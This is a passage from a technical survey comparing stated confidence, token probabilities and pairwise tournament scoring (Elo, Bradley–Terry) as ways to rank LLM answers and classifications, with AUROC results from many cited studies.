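| Mistral Small 24B | 0.710 | 0.804 | 0.064 | 0.030 | 0.774 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.729 | 0.827 | 0.065 | 0.033 | 0.794 |

Ties account for 72.5%, 68.3% and 66.5% of the gap. Breaking B-CARE's ties with Llama's probability raised AUROC to about 0.77–0.79. Shrivastava and colleagues had a somewhat smaller gain, 0.046, when they broke GPT-4's ties with Llama 2's probabilities. Much of the remaining gap came from wrong "against" labels. Llama rated some of these as having strong evidence but gave the label a probability near zero.

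These figures are close to a worst case. On the other three datasets, the seven-valued score had the higher AUROC for every labeling model, by 0.005 to 0.052. Averaged across all four datasets, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.760 and 0.761. They also come from different requests to the verifier, so rounding isn't the only difference between them. Reducing B-CARE to two values, according to whether the chosen label had the strongest evidence, lowered AUROC more consistently. In the main experiments, which ran the verifier through a different service, AUROC fell for every combination of model and dataset, and the average dropped from 0.735 to 0.654.

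Sabbaghan and Caragea also asked the verifier for decimal ratings between 0 and 3. The average AUROC was 0.735 with or without decimals. The decimal ratings did better on the COVID-19 tweets, where ties had hurt performance the most, and worse on a set of older tweets about topics such as atheism and abortion.

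## Five open models: the same answers scored in different contexts

A token's probability depends on the text before it, so the same answer gets a different score after a different prompt. The comparisons so far have judged stated confidence against a single token probability for each answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang measured how much the change in context affects this comparison.

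Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (school science), TruthfulQA and four MMLU subjects. There were 20 combinations of model and question set, each with 734 to 1,155 answers. In reply to a prompt from Tian and colleagues, each model wrote a short answer in its own words and the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the right-or-wrong label the same and changed only the scoring context. This is the text placed before the answer when they read its token probability.

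For an answer of N tokens, the token score is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

token score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Correct answers are the positives.

### Three contexts

| User's message | Start of the model's reply | Mean token score | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question, then "Answer:" | Nothing | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| The question alone | "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.702 |
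| A request for a best guess and its probability | "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

In the context where the models wrote the answers (the last row), token probability ranks the answers better than stated confidence does, by 0.055. After a bare question (the first row), stated confidence ranks them better by 0.134. An evaluator could reach either conclusion from the same answers, depending on the context used for scoring.

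The context also raised the average token score from 0.149 to 0.732. Rescaling alone can't change AUROC, so some right answers must have moved above wrong ones.

A likely reason is that chat models often answer a bare question in a full sentence. The probability of a short answer then has two factors:

P(answer) = P(short reply) × P(answer | short reply)

Suppose a right answer has factors of 0.02 and 0.95, and a wrong answer to another question has factors of 0.20 and 0.40. The wrong answer scores higher, 0.080 against 0.019, because a short reply is more likely for its question. If the prompt includes an instruction to reply briefly, the first factor is close to 1 for both answers, and the scores become about 0.95 for the right answer and 0.40 for the wrong one.

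Token AUROC was higher in the generating context than after the bare question in all 20 combinations, and the 95% interval for the change excluded zero in 17. In 13 combinations, which score was better depended on the context, and in eight of these the intervals supported a clear difference between the scores in both contexts. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed the same change in token AUROC on every question set.

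For base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, token AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations. This fits the explanation, since a base model is less likely to reply in polite sentences, but three of the five base models followed the requested format so rarely that Kim and Kang could use only 12–37% of their answers.

### The instruction matters most

To find the cause, Kim and Kang built up the prompt in stages and read the same answers after each version. These are the average token AUROCs:

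| User's message | Reply starts with "Answer:" | Reply starts with "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Full prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 |

Most of the improvement comes from the instruction to give only a short guess, which doesn't mention confidence. Adding the request for a probability slightly lowers AUROC or leaves it almost unchanged. The effect of each edit depends on the order in which the edits are made, so the table doesn't show how much each part of the prompt contributes regardless of order.

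The bare question is a weak baseline, which limits what the headline result shows. With the short-guess instruction as the baseline instead, moving to the generating context changes the AUROC gap between the two scores by only 0.050 on average, and the intervals do not support any change in which score has the higher AUROC. The same score will usually come out ahead under two sensible prompts, or at least the results will not clearly conflict.

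The effect was also small when the models chose a lettered option. The gap changed by an average of 0.043, and which score was better never changed, because even the simplest prompt in that test asked for a letter. The medical exam comparisons also used letters, so this problem probably doesn't affect them.

Published comparisons vary in the context they use. Kim and Kang examined fifteen methods from twelve studies and found that eleven stated the context for the probability score. Six of those used a prompt that doesn't ask for confidence, and five used one that does.

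### Which tokens to include

An evaluator must also choose how to combine the probabilities of several tokens. Using only the first token instead of the geometric mean changed the AUROC gap by an average of 0.070 after the bare question and by 0.026 in the generating context.

The first token can be a very good score. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, skip punctuation and labels to find the first meaningful token of the answer, then measure how concentrated the probabilities are at that position:

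score = 1 − H / ln K

Here H is the entropy of the K = 100 most probable tokens. The score is 0.93 if one token has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and 0.85 if each has 0.5. On factual questions, this score had an average AUROC of 0.820 across three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning among ten samples and 0.700 for stated confidence. The gap between this score and stated confidence varied widely, and for Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, stated confidence had an AUROC 0.002 higher. An outsider could only approximate this score for a closed model, because access is usually limited to the probabilities of 20 tokens per position.

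In longer replies, the choice of which tokens to average can affect the AUROC. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, studied systems that act on high-scoring answers and send the rest to a person. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, wrote a short answer and a longer explanation in separate labeled fields. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.80 when averaged over the short answer alone and 0.64 when averaged over the entire reply.

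About four fifths of the reply consisted of formatting and explanation, which can easily outweigh the answer. Suppose the answer tokens of one reply have a geometric mean of 0.95 and the rest 0.70, while another reply has 0.60 and 0.85. Averaging over everything gives

0.95^0.2 × 0.70^0.8 = 0.74 and 0.60^0.2 × 0.85^0.8 = 0.79

so the reply with the less certain answer ranks higher because its explanation was more predictable.

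Forcing the output format can also make the model look more certain than it was, because a system that permits only certain tokens removes the others and rescales the probabilities of those that remain. Alves and Vermeersch avoided this by computing the probabilities in a separate pass without the restriction.

Stated confidence did badly in the same study, with an AUROC of 0.57 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.58) and only eight distinct values across more than 10,000 answers. No threshold on stated confidence selected a group of answers that was at least 90% correct, while a threshold on token probability selected 71.8% of the answers at that accuracy and 15.4% at 95%. All the results come from one small model, and about 98% of the questions required finding an answer in a given passage, so the AUROC of 0.57 is weak evidence of how well stated confidence would work for a large closed model.

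The study also tested a score that works with closed models. A separate classifier, trained on 74,873 answers labeled for correctness, read the passage, question and answer as text. Its AUROC was 0.80, the same as token probability's, and both averaged 0.73 on six new datasets. But when accepted answers on the new datasets had to be 95% accurate, the classifier could accept no more than 0.4% of them all. This option suits an organization that has many graded answers from the same task. Both researchers work for Egen AI, a consulting company that funded the study.

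### Rating a supplied answer

Evaluators sometimes ask a model to rate an answer it didn't write. To test how well this works, Kim and Kang inserted an answer after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. They didn't tell the model where the answer came from.

The dataset's correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence on average than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The correct answer scored higher in 32% of the pairs, the same in 46% and lower in 22%. Counting each tie as half gives 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.55, barely above the 0.50 expected by chance.

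This is much lower than the AUROC of 0.702 for the models' own answers. AUROC mostly compares answers to different questions, so a model can do fairly well by giving lower confidence on hard questions. Telling a right answer from a plausible wrong one to the same question requires more knowledge. The pairs also include only questions that another model got wrong, so they overrepresent hard questions, which would lower the result too. The models did give low confidence to absurd answers, averaging 0.183 when the supplied answer belonged to a different question.

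An answer's wording affected the models' confidence more than its correctness did. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of many answers, and the models gave the main form 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative. When Kim and Kang supplied the alternative form, the correct answer got slightly less confidence than the plausible wrong one. When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer.

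Models also report more confidence in an answer when told that they wrote it than when told that the user did. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense had models rate their confidence in each of the four options of multiple-choice questions. The four ratings should add up to 100%, but they added up to between 135% and 243%, depending on the method, when the answers were attributed to the user, and to between 198% and 315% when they were attributed to the model. A uniform reduction in confidence would leave the ranking unchanged, so attributing answers to the user may help calibration without improving AUROC.

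### The reporting checklist

Kim and Kang use their results to list what a comparison should report. The last column gives the average change in the AUROC gap between stated confidence and token probability, where they measured one.

| Item | What to report | Change in AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|
| Generating prompt | The prompt and sampling settings that produced the answer | not isolated |
| Scored answer | Whether the token score and the label both refer to the model's own answer | 0.061–0.093 |
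| Scoring context | All the text before the scored answer, and where the answer starts | 0.189 |
| Token aggregation | How the token probabilities are combined | 0.026–0.070 |
| Correctness rule | How answers are graded, and the answer format | 0.027–0.033 |
| Metrics | A ranking metric such as AUROC beside calibration error | not applicable |
| Calibration estimator | The formula for calibration error and its bins | none |
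| Uncertainty | Paired intervals for the gap | not applicable |
| Supplied answer | Its source and exact wording | not applicable |

The second row covers an easily missed mistake some evaluators make, which is to read the token probability of the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own answer. If the model was wrong, the reference is a different answer and tends to get a low probability, so the score looks better at detecting errors than it is. The score also can't be used in practice, when nobody knows the reference answer.

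The list has no entry for ties. This matters little for AUROC when ties get half credit, but anyone reporting average precision for stated confidence should also state the tie rule and the software used. Evaluators of closed models without logprobs can skip the token items, but the other items still apply.

### Images, with token probabilities from GPT-4o

Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, compared both scores on multiple-choice questions about images. Their seven models include two closed ones, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, whose interface returned token probabilities. The token score is the probability of the chosen option's label divided by the total for all the options. The models also stated a confidence for each option. Correct answers are the positives, and each cell below gives AUROC, then AUPRC, for three of the benchmarks:

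| Model and score | MMBench | MMStar | ConBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, token | 0.913 / 0.988 | 0.740 / 0.775 | 0.905 / 0.982 |
| GPT-4o, stated | 0.697 / 0.927 | 0.590 / 0.589 | 0.777 / 0.944 |
| GPT-4o mini, token | 0.887 / 0.976 | 0.658 / 0.628 | 0.805 / 0.930 |
| GPT-4o mini, stated | 0.776 / 0.927 | 0.619 / 0.546 | 0.648 / 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, token | 0.904 / 0.985 | 0.683 / 0.795 | 0.857 / 0.953 |
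| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, stated | 0.459 / 0.875 | 0.439 / 0.596 | 0.359 / 0.749 |

Token probability had the higher AUROC for all seven models on these three benchmarks. On MMBench, the AUPRC of 0.875 for Qwen's stated confidence is no better than chance, because the model was right about 88% of the time. Dang and colleagues gave a confidence of 50 to any reply without a usable number, which may have distorted some of the stated scores.

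The drop in GPT-4o's token AUROC to 0.528 on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, looks like an error. Dang and colleagues attribute such drops to task difficulty, but the published AUPRC and its normalized version together imply that GPT-4o got only about 21% of the answers right, while the small open models got 76–82%. A fault in reading or grading GPT-4o's answers seems more likely.

Dang and colleagues then combined the two scores in a logistic regression with five inputs: the token score, the stated confidence, the agreement between them, the gap in token probability between the top two options, and how concentrated the probability was across all the options. They fitted the weights on labeled questions and kept every weight at zero or above, so that stronger evidence could never lower the combined score.

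The combination greatly reduced calibration error but did little to improve ranking. Across GPT-4o and the five open models on the three benchmarks, its AUROC was higher than the better single score's in nine of 18 cases and lower in the other nine. For GPT-4o, the differences were all between −0.011 and +0.001. An evaluator who already has good token probabilities for a multiple-choice task gains almost nothing in ranking by also asking the model for its confidence.

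### From open models to closed ones

With open models, Kim and Kang could place any answer after any text and read its probability. The interfaces of closed models normally return logprobs only for tokens the model has just written, so an evaluator who can get them will usually read them in the generating context, which gave the best rankings in this experiment. The evaluator still has to choose which tokens to include. Logprobs from closed models must also depend on context, but the size of the effect is unknown. Kim and Kang did not test closed models or reasoning before the answer.

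It is much less safe to assume that the best score for an open model is also the best for a closed one. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, tested models that locate where to click in a screenshot. They ranked eight scores by how well each detected wrong clicks, first on the open Qwen2.5-VL 72B and then on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average rank correlation between the open model and the closed ones was 0.08 (95% interval −0.22 to 0.37), where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Even among the closed models and datasets, the average correlation was 0.13.

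The AUROC of stated confidence varied greatly between providers. When the models gave their confidence together with the click, it averaged 0.82 for Gemini, 0.67 for GPT-5.4 and 0.55 for Claude over four datasets. Gemini's highest AUROC was 0.966, on a dataset where nearly all its stated confidences were 0 or 1. But Gemini was right on only 45% of that dataset, compared with 88–96% for the open models, so a systematic problem, such as replies in the wrong format, may have caused both the failures and the confidences of 0.

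Kumar and colleagues recommend ranking the candidate scores again on labeled examples from the closed model itself. The order of the eight scores barely changed when they used between 10% and 50% of the data for this step, so the labeled set doesn't have to be large.

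## Ranking by pairwise comparison instead of stated numbers

An evaluator can avoid the ties that stated confidence produces by asking the model which of two items is more likely to be positive, repeating this for many pairs, and turning the wins and losses into a score for each item. This needs only text output, so it works with any closed model, but it takes several times as many calls as asking for a confidence score for each item.

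### A tournament between items

Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025), in *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, score items with Elo ratings, a system from chess. Every item starts with a rating near 1000. After a match between items A and B, A's rating changes to

new rating of A = e_A + K × (w − P), where P = 1 / (1 + 10^((e_B − e_A)/400))

Here e_A and e_B are the current ratings, w is 1 if the model chose A and 0 if it chose B, and P is A's chance of winning as predicted from those ratings. K, set to 32, limits how far one match can move a rating.

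If both items start at 1000, P is 0.5, so the winner rises 16 points to 1016 and the loser falls to 984. In a rematch, P for the higher-rated item is 0.546, so it would gain only 14.5 points with another win but drop 17.5 with a loss.

Elo ratings rarely tie because a win over a strong opponent earns more points, whereas counting wins over ten matches would allow only 11 different scores. Yoon and colleagues also vary the starting ratings at random, which breaks any remaining ties by chance.

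Every item plays once per round. Yoon and colleagues compared three ways of choosing opponents:

- Random pairing draws two items at a time.
- Graph pairing treats past matches as links in a network and pairs the items farthest apart in it, which reduces rematches.
- Swiss pairing sorts the items by rating, divides them into groups of eight, and pairs the highest with the lowest in each group, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. Opponents therefore have fairly similar ratings.

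The Bradley–Terry model is the main alternative to Elo. It gives each item a strength θ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

Bradley–Terry finds the strengths that best fit all the matches at once, whereas Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches. In simulations, *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) found that Bradley–Terry always outperformed Elo. An evaluator who has saved the match results from an Elo tournament can fit Bradley–Terry to them without any new model calls. The fit needs a small penalty on extreme strengths, because an unbeaten item would otherwise get an infinite strength.

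### AUROC on two datasets

Yoon and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and the open Llama 3.2 3B on two tasks. CoLA contains sentences from linguistics publications, and the positives are the grammatically acceptable ones. CliniFact pairs claims from clinical trials with abstracts, and the positives are the claims that the abstract supports. The AUROCs for yes/no answers below are derived from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

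| Model and dataset | AUROC, yes/no | AUROC, tournament | F1, yes/no | F1, tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, CoLA | 0.85 | 0.928 | 0.895 | 0.910 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, CoLA | 0.68 | 0.831 | 0.671 | 0.866 |
| GPT-4o mini, CliniFact | 0.80 | 0.883 | 0.701 | 0.753 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, CliniFact | 0.65 | 0.852 | 0.502 | 0.667 |

The gain is largest for Llama on CliniFact. When asked about one claim at a time, Llama accepted 98% of the supported claims but also about 68% of the unsupported ones. In a comparison it must choose between two claims, so its tendency to say "yes" no longer obscures how well it can separate supported claims from unsupported ones.

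The paper's text mislabels some of these figures. It gives the CoLA F1 scores as 0.831 and 0.928, which its results table lists as AUROCs. The table must be right about GPT-4o mini, because about 69% of the sentences are positive and the model got 12.7% wrong, so its F1 could be at most 1.38/(1.38 + 0.127), or 0.916, which is below 0.928. The text also reports that GPT-4o mini's F1 on CliniFact improved from 0.832 to 0.753, but 0.832 is its accuracy with yes/no answers.

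The tournament results are somewhat optimistic because Yoon and colleagues report the best round and pairing method for each model and dataset, both chosen on the evaluation data. This choice probably adds little to AUROC, which levels off after 10 to 20 rounds. The F1 scores benefit more because they also use the best cutoff on the same data. Calling every CoLA sentence acceptable would give an F1 of 0.82, well above Llama's 0.671, so much of Llama's improvement could come from a better cutoff alone. Yoon and colleagues also told the model it was an expert linguist in the CoLA comparison prompt, but not in the yes/no prompt.

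The study doesn't compare the tournament with stated confidence or token probabilities, although both were available for these models. It therefore shows that a tournament produces a usable AUROC, but not that the result is worth the computation.

### The number of calls

For 1,000 items, one round of comparisons takes 500 calls, so 10 to 20 rounds take 5,000 to 10,000, compared with 1,000 for stated confidence. Because each comparison contains two items, the model reads 10 to 20 times as much text as it would for stated confidence. The prompts also require a written reason for every choice, which adds output tokens. Comparing every pair once would take 499,500 calls.

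If an evaluator has labels and only wants to know how well a model separates the classes, they could skip the tournament, draw 1,000 random pairs of one positive and one negative item, and ask the model which item is positive. If the model is right 90% of the time, the standard error of that accuracy is about 0.01. The accuracy measures the model's comparisons directly, but this method gives no item a score, and the result is not the AUROC of any particular ranking.

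### Pairwise comparison against other scores

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) includes the kind of comparison the tournament study lacks, but it measures rank correlation with human judgments instead of AUROC. Models rated fear in statements about immigration, negativity in campaign ads and grandstanding in congressional speeches. Rankings from pairwise comparisons with Bradley–Terry agreed better with human judgments than stated scores from 1 to 9, which clustered on a few numbers.

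Pairwise comparison lost that advantage when token probabilities were available. Licht and colleagues averaged the numbers from 1 to 9, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. With five examples in the prompt, the resulting scores from Qwen2.5 72B had correlations of 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66 with the human rankings on the three tasks. Pairwise comparison had correlations of 0.84, 0.87 and 0.56, even though it also used token probabilities and showed each pair in several arrangements. An evaluator who can get logprobs therefore has little reason to use pairwise comparison.

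### Relative confidence

Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, who had earlier used Llama 2 as a surrogate for GPT-4, applied pairwise comparison to answer confidence in *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025). They first had each model answer 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice datasets. They then showed it two questions with its own answers and asked which one it was more confident it had answered correctly. They compared each question with up to 15 randomly chosen others and converted the choices into scores using Elo, Bradley–Terry or TrueSkill, a rating system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

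The table gives the average AUROC, with correct answers as the positives. The relative confidence results use the best of the three rating systems. The repeated-sampling score combines the answers and stated confidences from 15 samples.

| Model | Stated confidence | Relative confidence | Gain | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.575 | 0.856 | 0.281 | 0.774 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.627 | 0.713 | 0.086 | 0.700 |
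| GPT-4 | 0.642 | 0.719 | 0.077 | 0.730 |
| GPT-4o | 0.698 | 0.763 | 0.065 | 0.774 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.685 | 0.713 | 0.028 | 0.726 |

Relative confidence beat a single stated number for every model, but repeated sampling beat relative confidence for three of the four closed models. Averaged over all five models, relative confidence with TrueSkill led repeated sampling by 0.012, but only because of Llama. Over the four closed models, repeated sampling led by about 0.005 on average.

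Like the surrogate study, the paper emphasizes accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. On this metric, relative confidence beats repeated sampling for every model except Claude. Part of the difference may come from answer accuracy, because repeated sampling can select a different final answer, while relative confidence always scores the original one.

The choice of rating system had little effect, changing AUROC by at most 0.024 for any model. Having GPT-4o choose the harder of two questions without seeing its answers had a larger effect, lowering the paper's main metric from 0.872 to 0.819. That is still close to the 0.840 from stated confidence, so question difficulty accounts for much of GPT-4o's confidence. Asking GPT-4o to reason about each comparison slightly lowered the metric, to 0.868.

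### Position bias

A model's choice can depend on which item comes first. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave four models 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and forced them to choose. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

Reversals at these rates do less damage to a tournament than one might expect, because most involve items that are hard to separate anyway. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) had six models compare school texts by how easy they are to understand, and student essays by quality. On the school texts, GPT-5.4 mini chose the same text in both orders for 66% of the pairs that human raters placed closest together and 96% of those they placed farthest apart. Gemma 3 4B chose the same text in both orders for only 22% of all pairs, and whenever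 its two answers conflicted, it had picked whichever text came first. Its final ranking still had a correlation of 0.676 with the human ranking, close to GPT-5.4 nano's 0.691.

Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the accuracy of the final ranking correlated at 0.90 with consistency on the farthest pairs, but only at 0.25 with consistency on the closest pairs. Inconsistency on close pairs should also have little effect on AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on the order of two positives or two negatives. Position bias will lower AUROC most when many positives and negatives look alike.

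Brocai and Becker showed the model every pair in both orders, so a pure preference for the first position canceled out. Yoon and colleagues don't describe such a control. Randomizing the order turns the bias into noise, which more rounds can average out. But if a Swiss-pairing script always lists the higher-rated item first, a model that favors the first position will keep confirming the existing ratings, and early rating errors could persist.

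Showing both orders doubles the number of calls. A cheaper remedy is to estimate the bias along with the strengths, an extension of Bradley–Terry that *DIAL* (2026) describes. When item i comes first, the model becomes

log-odds that i wins = θᵢ − θⱼ + δ

where δ is the advantage of the first position. This works if the order varies enough for the fit to separate the advantage from the items' strengths. A single δ can't correct a bias that is much stronger for some pairs than for others.

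### Circular preferences

A model may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then no set of scores can match all three choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether such inconsistencies are only random noise around one ranking. Seven open models repeatedly compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Noise around a single ranking could not explain any model's choices on any task, even when the prompt and presentation order were fixed.

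Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several rankings. A mixture of rankings often predicted the model's choices better than a single one, but one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on city populations and half-lives. Like those two quantities, the classification tasks in this report have right answers, so a single score may be an adequate summary for a strong model.

An evaluator can check for circular preferences without any labels. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples would be circular. A random tournament of 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons among 1,000 items contains roughly 170 to 1,300 triples in which every pair has been compared, which is enough for a rough estimate. Graph pairing would leave far fewer, because it avoids pairing two items that have already been compared with the same third item.

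A model that produces few circular triples can still give different rankings from one run to the next. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small open models rank people for housing assistance and emergency care. Llama had the fewest circular triples on all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings were the most consistent between runs. Pokharel and colleagues recommend measuring both circular triples and consistency between runs, which requires running the tournament twice. If circular triples are rare but the two rankings differ, more comparisons should help.

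### Thresholds for new data

An Elo rating depends on the other items in the tournament. Each match transfers points from the loser to the winner, so the average rating stays the same whatever share of the items is positive.

Suppose half of the messages in a batch break a rule, and violations settle at ratings of 1100 and harmless messages at 900. A moderator who wants to miss very few violations sets the cutoff at 950. In the next batch, only 5% of the messages are violations. If the gap between the classes stays at 200 points, violations settle at 1190 and harmless messages at 990, so the old cutoff flags everything. This shift doesn't affect AUROC within each batch.

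Bradley–Terry has the same problem, because adding a constant to every strength leaves the predicted outcomes unchanged. Shrivastava and colleagues rescale their scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. One question in every batch therefore gets a confidence of 0, even if the model answered every question correctly.

The evaluator can rate a fixed set of reference items once, freeze their ratings, and compare each new item only with them. A new item's score then no longer depends on the rest of its batch, so the evaluator can score items one at a time. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) uses this approach to score patients' risk of death, with a model fine-tuned on pairs of patients. Among new intensive-care patients, those scoring above the training patients' median had 4.8 times the hazard of death of those below it (95% confidence interval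 3.74 to 6.15).

### More thresholds from one or two calls

If the aim is only to adjust a classifier's operating point, other methods take less computation than a tournament. The simplest is to change the prompt. Yoon and colleagues did this by telling their models that one kind of error was worse than the other. Asking for higher recall worked on CoLA, where GPT-4o mini's recall rose from 0.877 to 0.929, but had no effect on CliniFact. Asking for higher precision hardly helped GPT-4o mini and lowered Llama's precision on both datasets.

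*Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs* (Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to stated probabilities instead. Across 11 yes/no datasets, three models each produced only 16 to 23 different stated probabilities, while one model's token probabilities took 41,671 different values. In a separate test, more detailed instructions raised that model's count of different stated values from 28 to 179, but PR-AUC fell from 0.775 to 0.633.

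Their simplest method shuffles tied items with a little noise, as Shrivastava and colleagues did in their surrogate study, and needs no labels. A second method trains a small neural network on labeled items to correct the stated probabilities and to choose how much noise to add. A third gives the network two stated probabilities per item, one of them sampled at a higher temperature. These are the results on the combined datasets:

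| Score | Calls per item | Distinct scores | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 1 | 15 | 0.73 |
| With small random noise | 1 | 18,673 | 0.72 |
| With learned correction and noise | 1 | 20,596 | 0.74 |
| The same, from two stated probabilities | 2 | 20,607 | 0.79 |
| Average of 20 stated probabilities | 20 | 2,291 | 0.78 |

The noise gives the operator thousands of thresholds but doesn't improve the ranking. Only the methods that ask the model more than once clearly improve PR-AUC. The two-call method's lead over the average of 20 is uncertain, because its margin of error is 0.05. Setting up the two-call method also takes more sampling than the table shows, because Beyazit and colleagues trained it on 20 samples per labeled item.

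Random noise can also make the same item pass the filter one day and fail it the next. An operator who needs repeatable decisions can compute the noise from the item's text, so that identical items always get the same score.
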